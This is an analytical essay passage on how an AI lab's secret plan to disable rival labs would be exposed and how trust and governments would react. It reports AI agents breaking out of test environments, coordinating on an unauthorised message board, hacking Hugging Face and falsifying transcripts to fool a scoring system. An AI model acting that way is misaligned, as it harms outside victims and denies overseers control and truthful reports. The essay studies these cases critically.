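OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it was responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

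The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution took nine days from the break-in, and OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted a day later, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

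Two detailed reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and the other from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It did not examine how OpenAI had handled its investigation, so the account of 17 to 20 July relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

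This episode probably makes it look too easy to identify who was behind a caught attempt. OpenAI had no reason to hide and helped to solve the mystery by calling Hugging Face, the victim, whereas a saboteur would not have called. Hugging Face might have worked out the answer from the server name, but that would have taken longer, and a deliberate attacker would have tried not to leave the name behind. The agents did look for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. But the agents did this to fool the test's scoring system, not to frustrate a police investigation.

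In other ways an attempted pivotal act would be easier to trace. A lab whose computers stop working will notice immediately, whereas a company may take days to discover that somebody has copied its data. Few organisations could carry out such an attack, and the labs that were still running would have a strong reason to help find the culprit.

The victim's investigation also looks more dependable than the attacker's own monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

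Even when investigators identify the lab, they may not learn whether it meant to attack. A lab that had disabled a rival's computers could claim that its agents had escaped during a test, and after July 2026 many people would find that believable. Wijk and colleagues could say what the agents were trying to do because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A guilty lab could withhold such records or alter them before handing them over.

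Using AI agents in place of human accomplices could leave fewer people who might talk, but agents can also produce a very large written record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a group that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Any employee with access to a record like that could copy it and leave.

### Whether a quick success would make secrecy unnecessary

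One objection is that a lab that stopped every rival project in an afternoon would need secrecy only until it had finished, and might then announce what it had done. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy, and that one exposed after achieving its aim hasn't failed. The Hugging Face case gives the objection some support. Nine days is quick for an investigation, but Willison notes that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several of the company's computer clusters in under thirteen hours.

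The usual reply is that even a short attack requires secrecy beforehand, possibly for years. In Grimes's model, the period of secrecy begins when the first people learn of the plan. If 500 people know for five years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any given year, the lab has a 14% chance of keeping the plan secret until the attack.

This reply works well for the kind of institution Critch has in mind, which recruits and prepares for a pivotal act over a long period. It is much weaker for a lab that decides late. If fifty people decide on an attack and carry it out within a month, their chance of being exposed before they act is less than 1% at the same leak rate. But they would be attempting something unprecedented after a few weeks' preparation, and would have to rely heavily on their AI to get it right.

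The objection also assumes that the act works, which the lab can't know in advance. If the act disables one rival but not the others, investigators will have as long as they need to find out who was responsible, and the lab will still need the cooperation of the people it attacked.

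## How deep the loss of trust would go and how far it would spread

According to Premise 2, outsiders who learn of a plan or an attempt will trust both the lab and other safety-minded actors less. Research on similar losses of trust, in settings as different as job interviews, car safety and a fake vaccination campaign, supports the first prediction fairly well. Whether the second holds depends much more on which other actors are present and how closely they resemble the lab.

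### Integrity and competence breaches

In a competence breach, somebody loses other people's trust by failing to do something well, as when a lab lets thieves copy its model. A lab that plans to hack its competitors commits an integrity breach, because it loses trust over what it was willing to do.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues explain why people react so differently to failures of competence and failures of honesty. Most of us assume that skilled people sometimes perform badly, so we infer little about someone's skill from one failure. But we also assume that honest people don't cheat whatever the temptation, so we treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of a dishonest character. Later honesty hardly helps to restore trust, because dishonest people also behave honestly when somebody is watching.

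To test this, the researchers asked students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter raised an accusation from the applicant's last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she had done it because she didn't know the tax code well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

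The accusation alone did a great deal of damage, even though the recruiter had no proof in either version. In a pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after hearing it. On a seven-point scale, the accusation of deliberate misfiling cut their rating of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 and their willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00. The accusation of ignorance cut the same ratings from 5.32 to 3.51 and from 5.28 to 3.26.

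How she answered the accusation also mattered. In an experiment with 200 students, those who heard her accused of deliberate misfiling rated her integrity at 4.39 if she denied it and 2.73 if she apologised. When the accusation was ignorance, an apology worked better than a denial (5.32 to 4.27).

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that either cleared her or found her guilty. Where the board found her guilty, the average ratings were:

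| What she had done | Her earlier answer | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled through ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Misfiled through ignorance | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* quotes one of the researchers, Kurt Dirks, as saying that trust is very difficult to repair once people blame a breach on someone's integrity. The study's integrity ratings support this. Students rated a job applicant's integrity fairly high when she apologized for ignorance, but not when she apologized for fraud. However, they were almost as willing to hire her after an apology for fraud as after one for incompetence. A false denial reduced their willingness to hire her much more than the fraud itself did.

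The hiring scores probably understate how far a lab's partners would back away. The board had let the applicant keep her licence, and the job was only a one-year contract. The students also rated the apologetic fraudster as very competent, at 5.78. Skill makes up for some dishonesty in a tax accountant, but it makes dishonesty more frightening in a lab that can disable other companies' computers.

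A pivotal act also differs from tax fraud in its motive. Fuoli and colleagues, who apply this research to companies, describe an integrity breach as a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain. A lab that attacks its rivals to prevent extinction might not fit that description, and some people would judge it less harshly than an embezzler. Kim and colleagues use a broader definition, in which people trust someone's integrity when they think that person follows principles they find acceptable. The lab's good intentions don't help it much under that definition, because its competitors would object to the principle that it may break into their systems whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough.

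### Denials, confessions and accidents

The lab in the leaked-plan case would face a serious accusation with no proof of what its leaders intended, which is roughly the applicant's position at the end of the pilot study. It would be tempted to deny everything, and it might recover fully if the denial were true and somebody could confirm it. When the board cleared the applicant after she had denied deliberate fraud, students rated her integrity at 5.30, slightly higher than the pilot group had rated it before hearing any accusation.

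But the accountancy board had client files to audit, whereas nobody can audit what a lab's leaders privately meant by a memo, so an innocent lab could stay under suspicion for years. A guilty lab that denied the plan would risk being exposed by another leak. If it expected a second document to come out, it would do better to admit what it had planned, since a false denial lowered willingness to hire the applicant by more than a point. It could also dismiss the people responsible or submit to outside oversight. Kim and colleagues suggest both as possible remedies for organisations but didn't test them.

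Once the lab has been caught making an attempt and investigators have established its guilt, an apology would do little to restore its reputation for integrity. Outsiders might also reasonably wonder whether a team that botched an attack on four rivals can be relied on to build safe AI. The applicant in the experiments was either ignorant or dishonest, never both, so the results don't show how breaches of competence and integrity combine.

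A lab whose AI acted without orders is in a better position, at least at first. Nobody at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face break-in, so it looks like a competence breach. If the findings of the tax experiments apply here, a prompt apology is the best response to such a breach.

People still have to accept that explanation. As Kim and colleagues point out, their applicant did the same thing in every case, and only the explanation for it changed. OpenAI had not acted on several earlier warnings. The more warnings a lab ignores, the more its failure looks like a willingness to take risks with other people's computers, which is a matter of integrity.

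Competitors may doubt a lab that truthfully blames a runaway AI, because a guilty lab could make the same claim. Their doubt will be worse if one of the lab's staff once wrote a memo about disabling them.

### Harm from those who promise protection

Outsiders may judge a safety-minded lab more harshly than they would judge another company for the same conduct, because the lab claims to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied this reaction, known as betrayal aversion, in 2003. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes Koehler and Gershoff's main design. Participants chose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. With the first airbag, the driver had a 2% risk of dying in a serious accident. With the second, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill somebody who would otherwise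 have survived.

The second airbag is safer, since the total risk of death is 1.01%. Anyone who rejects it because the airbag itself might kill them roughly doubles their chance of dying. Yet people were significantly more likely to choose airbags and smoke alarms when the risks involved no such betrayal. The effect was weaker for vaccines.

Koehler and Gershoff also found that people judge a betrayal to be worse when the betrayer had a duty to protect. Participants thought treason was worse when committed by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. A safety-minded lab is in the officer's position. People would think it criminal for an ordinary software company to plan to sabotage its competitors, but if the plan came from a lab that had spent years warning about reckless AI projects, they would probably also feel deceived.

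This reaction isn't necessarily a bias. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) disputes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that such reactions are mistakes. The paper's position is stronger for a lab than for an airbag. The buyer of the second airbag already knows the full risk, so the thought of betrayal adds no information, whereas someone who learns of a pivotal-act plan finds out something new about what the lab might do next.

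Betrayal aversion varies a lot from person to person. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey experiment with 888 Americans in which over a third were averse to betrayal, which reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%. Aimone and colleagues asked 56 students for the lowest chance of a fair outcome at which they would risk money on another person's decision, and then for the lowest chance they would accept in a random draw with identical payoffs. About 45% were betrayal averse, and on average they required a 65% chance when relying on a person but only 41% for the draw. Another 32% were more willing to rely on the person, and across the whole group the difference was only about four percentage points.

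Exposure would probably divide a lab's partners into those who broke off contact and those who treated the plan as one more business risk. Those who stayed might insist on expensive protection against betrayal. Aimone and colleagues mention experiments in which managers often spent more on preventing betrayal by subordinates than a betrayal could have cost them.

The reaction also depends on how the harm comes about and who has to decide. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five studies and finds that betrayal aversion weakens when the betrayal is an omission rather than an action. This helps a lab whose AI escaped, because the lab failed to prevent the harm rather than ordering it. The aversion also weakens when people choose on someone else's behalf, so an official deciding whether the public should rely on the lab may react more calmly than the lab's own customers or employees.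 But that finding comes from choices about safety products, and officials have other reasons to be alarmed by a private company that plans attacks.

### Anthropic's change to its safety policy

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 gives some idea of how people who know an AI lab well react when it lets them down, which experiments with students can't show. The new version dropped the company's 2023 commitment never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

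Anthropic had always said it might amend the policy. An earlier version also let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic is prepared to cross such a threshold first.

Many of the angriest critics shared Anthropic's concern about catastrophe and had relied on what its employees told them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 employees had instead reassured people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company abandoned that position, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss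 critics and to recruit people who cared about safety.

Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held to account. A lab that justified sabotage by its consequences could expect a similar response. Its partners might accept that it had excellent reasons and still conclude that they couldn't rely on its word, because it might later find equally good reasons to break it.

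Anthropic's next promises were already less trusted. When Drake Thomas, an employee, wrote that the company was "committed" to further risk reporting under the new policy, Habryka objected that "intending" would be more accurate.

The loss of trust was far from total. Thomas admitted that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and said this showed poor judgement. Some critics gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking its rules later. Others in the field supported the change. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, thought voluntary slowdowns had been a good idea in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that this was no longer plausible.

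These reactions come from people who post about AI safety online, and such people may be harder to please than silent sympathisers. Saying one trusts a company less is also easier than refusing to work with it. Still, Anthropic had announced the change itself, broken no law and damaged nobody's property. None of that would be true of a secret plan to attack competitors.

### Blame that reaches bystanders

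Spillover is the spread of blame from the actor responsible to others who seem to belong to the same group. One example comes from Pakistan, where the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad in 2011, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The *Guardian* revealed this in July, two months after the Americans had found him. The Pakistani Taliban then issued religious edicts accusing health workers of regularly spying for the United States, and claimed that polio campaigns were an attempt to sterilise Muslim girls.

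*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the effect by comparing children born before and after the exposure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to districts at the 10th.

Their summary for the Cato Institute gives good reasons to believe that mistrust caused this. Vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had not been diverging before the exposure. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly in both, so a shortage of vaccinators is an unlikely explanation. Girls' rates fell more than boys', as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation rumour. Parents also became less likely to consult formal health workers when their children were sick, so the damage went beyond vaccines.

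Almost none of the health workers who lost parents' trust had anything to do with the CIA. The Taliban had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s, and the true story of the CIA's sham vaccination campaign made their false claims easier to believe. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) concluded that groups that want to sow mistrust can magnify the effect of such events.

Safety-minded AI actors already have determined opponents. David Sacks alleged fear-mongering when no plan to attack anyone had come to light. A leaked memo about disabling rivals' computers wouldn't prove him right, but it would make his charge more persuasive. It would do the same for wilder claims that everyone who worries about AI wants to seize control of it.

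We can't estimate the size of this effect from the Pakistani figures. They come from comparing districts, so they don't show how far vaccination fell nationally, and they combine the effect of the revelation with that of the Taliban's propaganda. The CIA had also disguised its operation as a vaccination campaign, which gave parents a specific reason to suspect later vaccinators. A lab that planned an attack from its own offices would give people less reason to suspect an unrelated campaign group. The comparison would be much closer if the lab had used safety work as cover, for example by mapping its competitors' systems during a joint security exercise.

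Companies also suffer for what others in their industry do. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King treat an industry's reputation as a kind of commons that any firm can spoil for the rest. Using data on American chemical companies, they found that an accident at one firm did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis. The harm decreased once the companies set up a body to regulate themselves.

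If AI labs are similar, a leaked plan would probably do more damage to other labs after July 2026 than before, because the public had by then heard of AI agents attacking an outside company. A credible industry body could limit the spread of distrust by giving outsiders a way to tell the labs apart, but the reaction to Anthropic's policy suggests that it would have to be more than a set of promises.

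*Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization* predicts that when a chemical causes an accident at one firm, investors will mark down other firms in proportion to how much of that chemical they use. It also predicts a stronger effect where regulators had already imposed sanctions on the chemical.

Safety-minded AI actors share arguments, methods and staff, so a leak about one could damage trust in the others. The most exposed would be those who had publicly argued that somebody must stop every other AI project, while a group that works on making chatbots more reliable would be at less risk.

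Distrust spread in a similar way when Anthropic changed its policy. Critics extended their doubts to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. Much of the case for such tests was that a bad result would lead a lab to stop. If labs don't keep commitments to stop, the tests achieve less, even when the evaluators do their work perfectly.

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, suggests that blame can also spread to people who share a way of thinking. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud in 2023, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety work. Three years after the conviction, reacting to Anthropic's new policy, the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger said he might have predicted Anthropic's and OpenAI's behaviour better by assuming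 that many people close to effective altruism resembled Bankman-Fried's circle, including in a tendency to justify deception and broken promises with shallow utilitarian reasoning.

Bensinger judged two AI companies partly by the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, because he saw in both cases a habit of excusing harm for the sake of the greater good. A pivotal-act plan would be a much clearer example of that habit than anything Anthropic did to its scaling policy. Bensinger is one person, though, and he was also responding to what the labs themselves had done.

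### When extremists help moderates

Research on protest movements gives some reason to expect that exposure would instead increase support for more moderate safety-minded actors. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil spent a week trying to block London's M25 motorway. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the campaign found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate climate group. Experiments on climate and animal advocacy have similarly found that people identify more with moderates when they have radicals to compare them with.

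A movement's radicals can make its moderates look more reasonable, which is called the positive radical flank effect. If it held for AI, one lab's exposure might improve the standing of everyone who opposed pivotal acts. Officials who had thought a campaign for an international treaty extreme might decide that its supporters were the sensible ones.

The effect is not dependable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about a protest movement, some of which included a radical wing. In one experiment, 485 people read about a British university cutting back its sustainable catering, and the radical wing increased support for the moderates. In another, 455 people read about fracking in the United States, and the radical wing mainly reduced support for the radicals themselves. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly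 to the tactics.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest reduces popular support for a movement. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, their six experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. After such protests, people identified less with the cause.

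These findings are compatible, because a radical act can put people off a cause while making its moderate wing look better by comparison. Disabling a competitor's computers would certainly count as harmful to others, so safety-minded actors should expect the damage to their cause. Whether moderates also benefit depends largely on whether people see them as separate from the culprit.

Friends of the Earth had its own name and had not blocked the motorway, so the public could easily tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. In Pakistan, a parent had no good way to tell an honest vaccinator from a spy. AI safety groups would fall somewhere between these two cases. A campaign group that had condemned pivotal acts for years before the leak could point to its record, but a rival lab that had hired a dozen of the culprit's former engineers would find it harder to distance itself. MIRI would have particular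 trouble because Yudkowsky's arguments for pivotal acts are so well known, even though the institute now campaigns for an international agreement.

Moderates who speak up only after the leak will look as if they are protecting themselves. Those who want to benefit from comparison with the exposed competitor therefore have reason to say in advance what they wouldn't do. This would help only if they meant it, since a later leak showing that they had privately made similar plans would draw them into the scandal too.

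The radical flank studies also assume that the extremists are a separate group whose tactics everyone can see. A lab with a secret plan would probably have passed for a moderate. If Friends of the Earth had been found planning to sabotage oil refineries, the public might have wondered what other respectable environmental groups were hiding. A leaked plan from a well-known safety-minded lab would raise the same doubt about its peers.

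The surveys measured whether people identified with a group and would support it, but a government considering whether to give a safety organisation access to confidential information cares more about whether the organisation's members will follow the rules. Someone might like Friends of the Earth much better than Just Stop Oil without knowing whether Friends of the Earth would keep information confidential.

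### Whether there is any trust left to lose

A sceptic might argue that people already distrust AI companies too much for a leaked plan to make much difference. Yudkowsky said he did not feel betrayed when Anthropic changed its scaling policy, as he probably would have if he had ever had the slightest confidence in it. OpenAI's founders also distrusted DeepMind without any leak.

The tax experiments lend some support to the idea that once people decide someone lacks integrity, further misconduct barely changes their opinion. Of the four groups of students who learned that the applicant was guilty, three rated her integrity between 2.62 and 2.72, whether she had lied about a mistake, admitted to fraud, or committed fraud and then lied about it.

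Students who learned that a job applicant had committed fraud and then lied about it were far less willing to hire her than students to whom she had admitted it, although both groups thought equally badly of her integrity. Competitors may likewise share security information for years with a lab they think badly of, and stop only when they learn that it has been planning to use such information against them.

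The Pakistani case also counts against the sceptic. The Taliban had attacked vaccines for about a decade before the CIA's campaign was exposed, and vaccination fell most where Islamist parties had the most support. Earlier suspicion had still left some trust to lose in those districts, and it seems to have made people readier to believe the worst.

Many people who distrust AI companies think the labs exaggerate what their products can do or put profit before safety. Far fewer have any reason to suspect that a lab would break into a competitor's data centre. Anthropic was in good standing with the public in March 2026, only weeks after it had rewritten its scaling policy, so at least one safety-minded lab had a lot of goodwill to lose. A lab with a worse reputation would lose less public goodwill, but its competitors would still want to know whether their computers were safe.

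## How governments treat a lab they think might act alone

Customers and allies can stop dealing with a lab they distrust, but a government can also stop others from dealing with it. Under Premise 3, governments would restrict safety-minded actors once a plan or attempt was exposed, which could happen in three ways. A government might punish only the lab responsible, by prosecuting its staff or banning its products. It might act against safety-minded actors as a group, by investigating campaigners and researchers who had planned nothing or by ending their access to officials. Or it might restrict advanced AI no matter who builds it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would dread the first two responses but might welcome the third.

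Almost all the evidence comes from the United States in 2026, under one administration. In one case, the government punished a safety-minded lab because, officials said, the lab might interfere with military operations.

### Powers the US government already has

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, makes it a crime to break into or deliberately damage someone else's computers, or to conspire to do so. The caught-attempt case would plainly fall under it. The leaked-plan case is less clear, because a conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and prosecutors might be unable to show that the memo was more than one employee's thought experiment.

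The US government can stop buying from a company that hasn't committed a crime. Two laws let the defence secretary go further and exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the first in 2010 because it was worried about foreign attacks on military computer systems. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. The second, from 2018, covers similar risks from "any person".

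The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders. A government that learned of a lab's plan to disable every rival might want the ability to do that itself, and try to take control of the lab's work instead of shutting it down.

Officials have also used laws that were not written for AI. The blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #179 Part 2* that the government once used export controls to temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

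### Anthropic's refusal and the February ban

The Pentagon trusted Anthropic for some time. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means to enforce those terms and couldn't see directly how the military used Claude.

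In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

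In a strategy document dated 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the same clause to be included in every AI contract. The document also called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", according to the forum post *When the court said Orwellian the Pentagon Anthropic ruling*. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

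The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and that Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

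The Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal" and of wanting to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the official reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Government lawyers made the same argument to the court later that month. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that they wrote that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" before or during an operation if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. They denied that the government was punishing the company for its speech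 and said that the problem was its "potential future conduct". Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reports that the Pentagon had come to question whether Anthropic was a "trusted partner".

A pivotal-act plan would inspire much the same fear, since officials would suspect the lab of being ready to use its technical power to overrule other people whenever it thought it should. They imposed sanctions on Anthropic without showing that it had ever tried to interfere with an operation.

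### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used both supply-chain laws. National security experts told Allyn (2026, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*) that the label is typically for contractors linked to foreign adversaries and that using it against an American company is highly unusual.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and that it had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic wasn't an "adversary" under the 2010 law.

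The fear of wartime sabotage held up poorly when she examined it. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that a new model might contain hidden flaws, as any company's might, and that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular.

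Lin doubted that officials had really been afraid. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

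Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, disagreed on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair concern, even if the officials who raised it acted partly out of anger, because an army has good reason to want to know that its tools will work.

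The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took this concern more seriously. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, saying it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the designation.

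On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation over the dissent of the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings could stand. Lin applied the law about adversaries, while the D.C. Circuit applied the law about "any person", which doesn't require a hostile motive. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic could train restrictions into Claude before delivery, so it didn't need access to the model afterward. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s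 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's finding that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The two courts still read the government's motives differently. Lin found that it had retaliated for public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Michael's later remarks fit the D.C. Circuit's reading, but he made them after the court had approved that explanation. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the military needed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

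For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

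### How an exposed plan would compare

The government's treatment of Anthropic supports premise 3 in one important way. Suspicion that the lab might act on its own judgement was enough for officials to impose sanctions within days. The D.C. Circuit then upheld one of those sanctions while accepting that the company meant well. A lab that had planned to disable its rivals to save humanity might also lose in court, even if it convinced the judge that it was sincere.

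If Lin's findings are right, officials were angry about public criticism and used the fear of sabotage as a pretext. The episode would then show how this administration treats a company that defies it, and would be weaker evidence of how a government treats a lab it truly fears. It would also show that a safety-minded lab can suffer a crackdown without planning a pivotal act, so exposing such a plan would cause only some of the harm.

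But exposure would weaken the defence that worked for Anthropic in California. Lin ruled in its favour partly because the government had no concrete reason to think it would sabotage its own product. A leaked memo about disabling competitors' computers would be much better evidence that a lab was a danger to the military than Amodei's essays and interviews were, though it wouldn't be proof. Officials could cite the memo in court to justify acting against the lab, whether they were really frightened or wanted revenge.

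The comparison is limited because Anthropic's restrictions were openly declared contract terms. The Pentagon had long worked under them and was free to buy from another supplier. Nobody accused Anthropic of planning to interfere with another company's computers. A secret plan to do so would be far more serious and would probably draw a harsher response.

A lab whose pivotal-act plan was exposed might not face a hostile response from every part of the government. Anthropic had refused the military something it wanted for its own operations, whereas military leaders might see a plan against commercial competitors as someone else's problem, at least until they worried that their own computers could be next. Some officials might even like a plan aimed mainly at Chinese labs.

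A government may also be reluctant to punish a lab whose technology it needs. The National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos in the spring while the Pentagon still considered its maker, Anthropic, a risk, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed. A lab that could plausibly stop every rival project would have something more valuable than Mythos. Its government might prosecute a few executives and keep the technology, perhaps under the Defense Production Act.

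Anthropic also survived the damage. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls one of the largest listings in history. But Lin had suspended the most dangerous sanction, the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, after less than a month, so the listing doesn't show that such sanctions are mild. If she hadn't, companies that depend on government contracts could hardly have kept Anthropic as a customer or supplier. A lab caught attacking a competitor couldn't count on the same relief, and it would also face criminal charges.

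### The milder response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, something Anthropic had never done to the Pentagon. Yet the known official response to the break-in was mainly inquiries and proposed laws.

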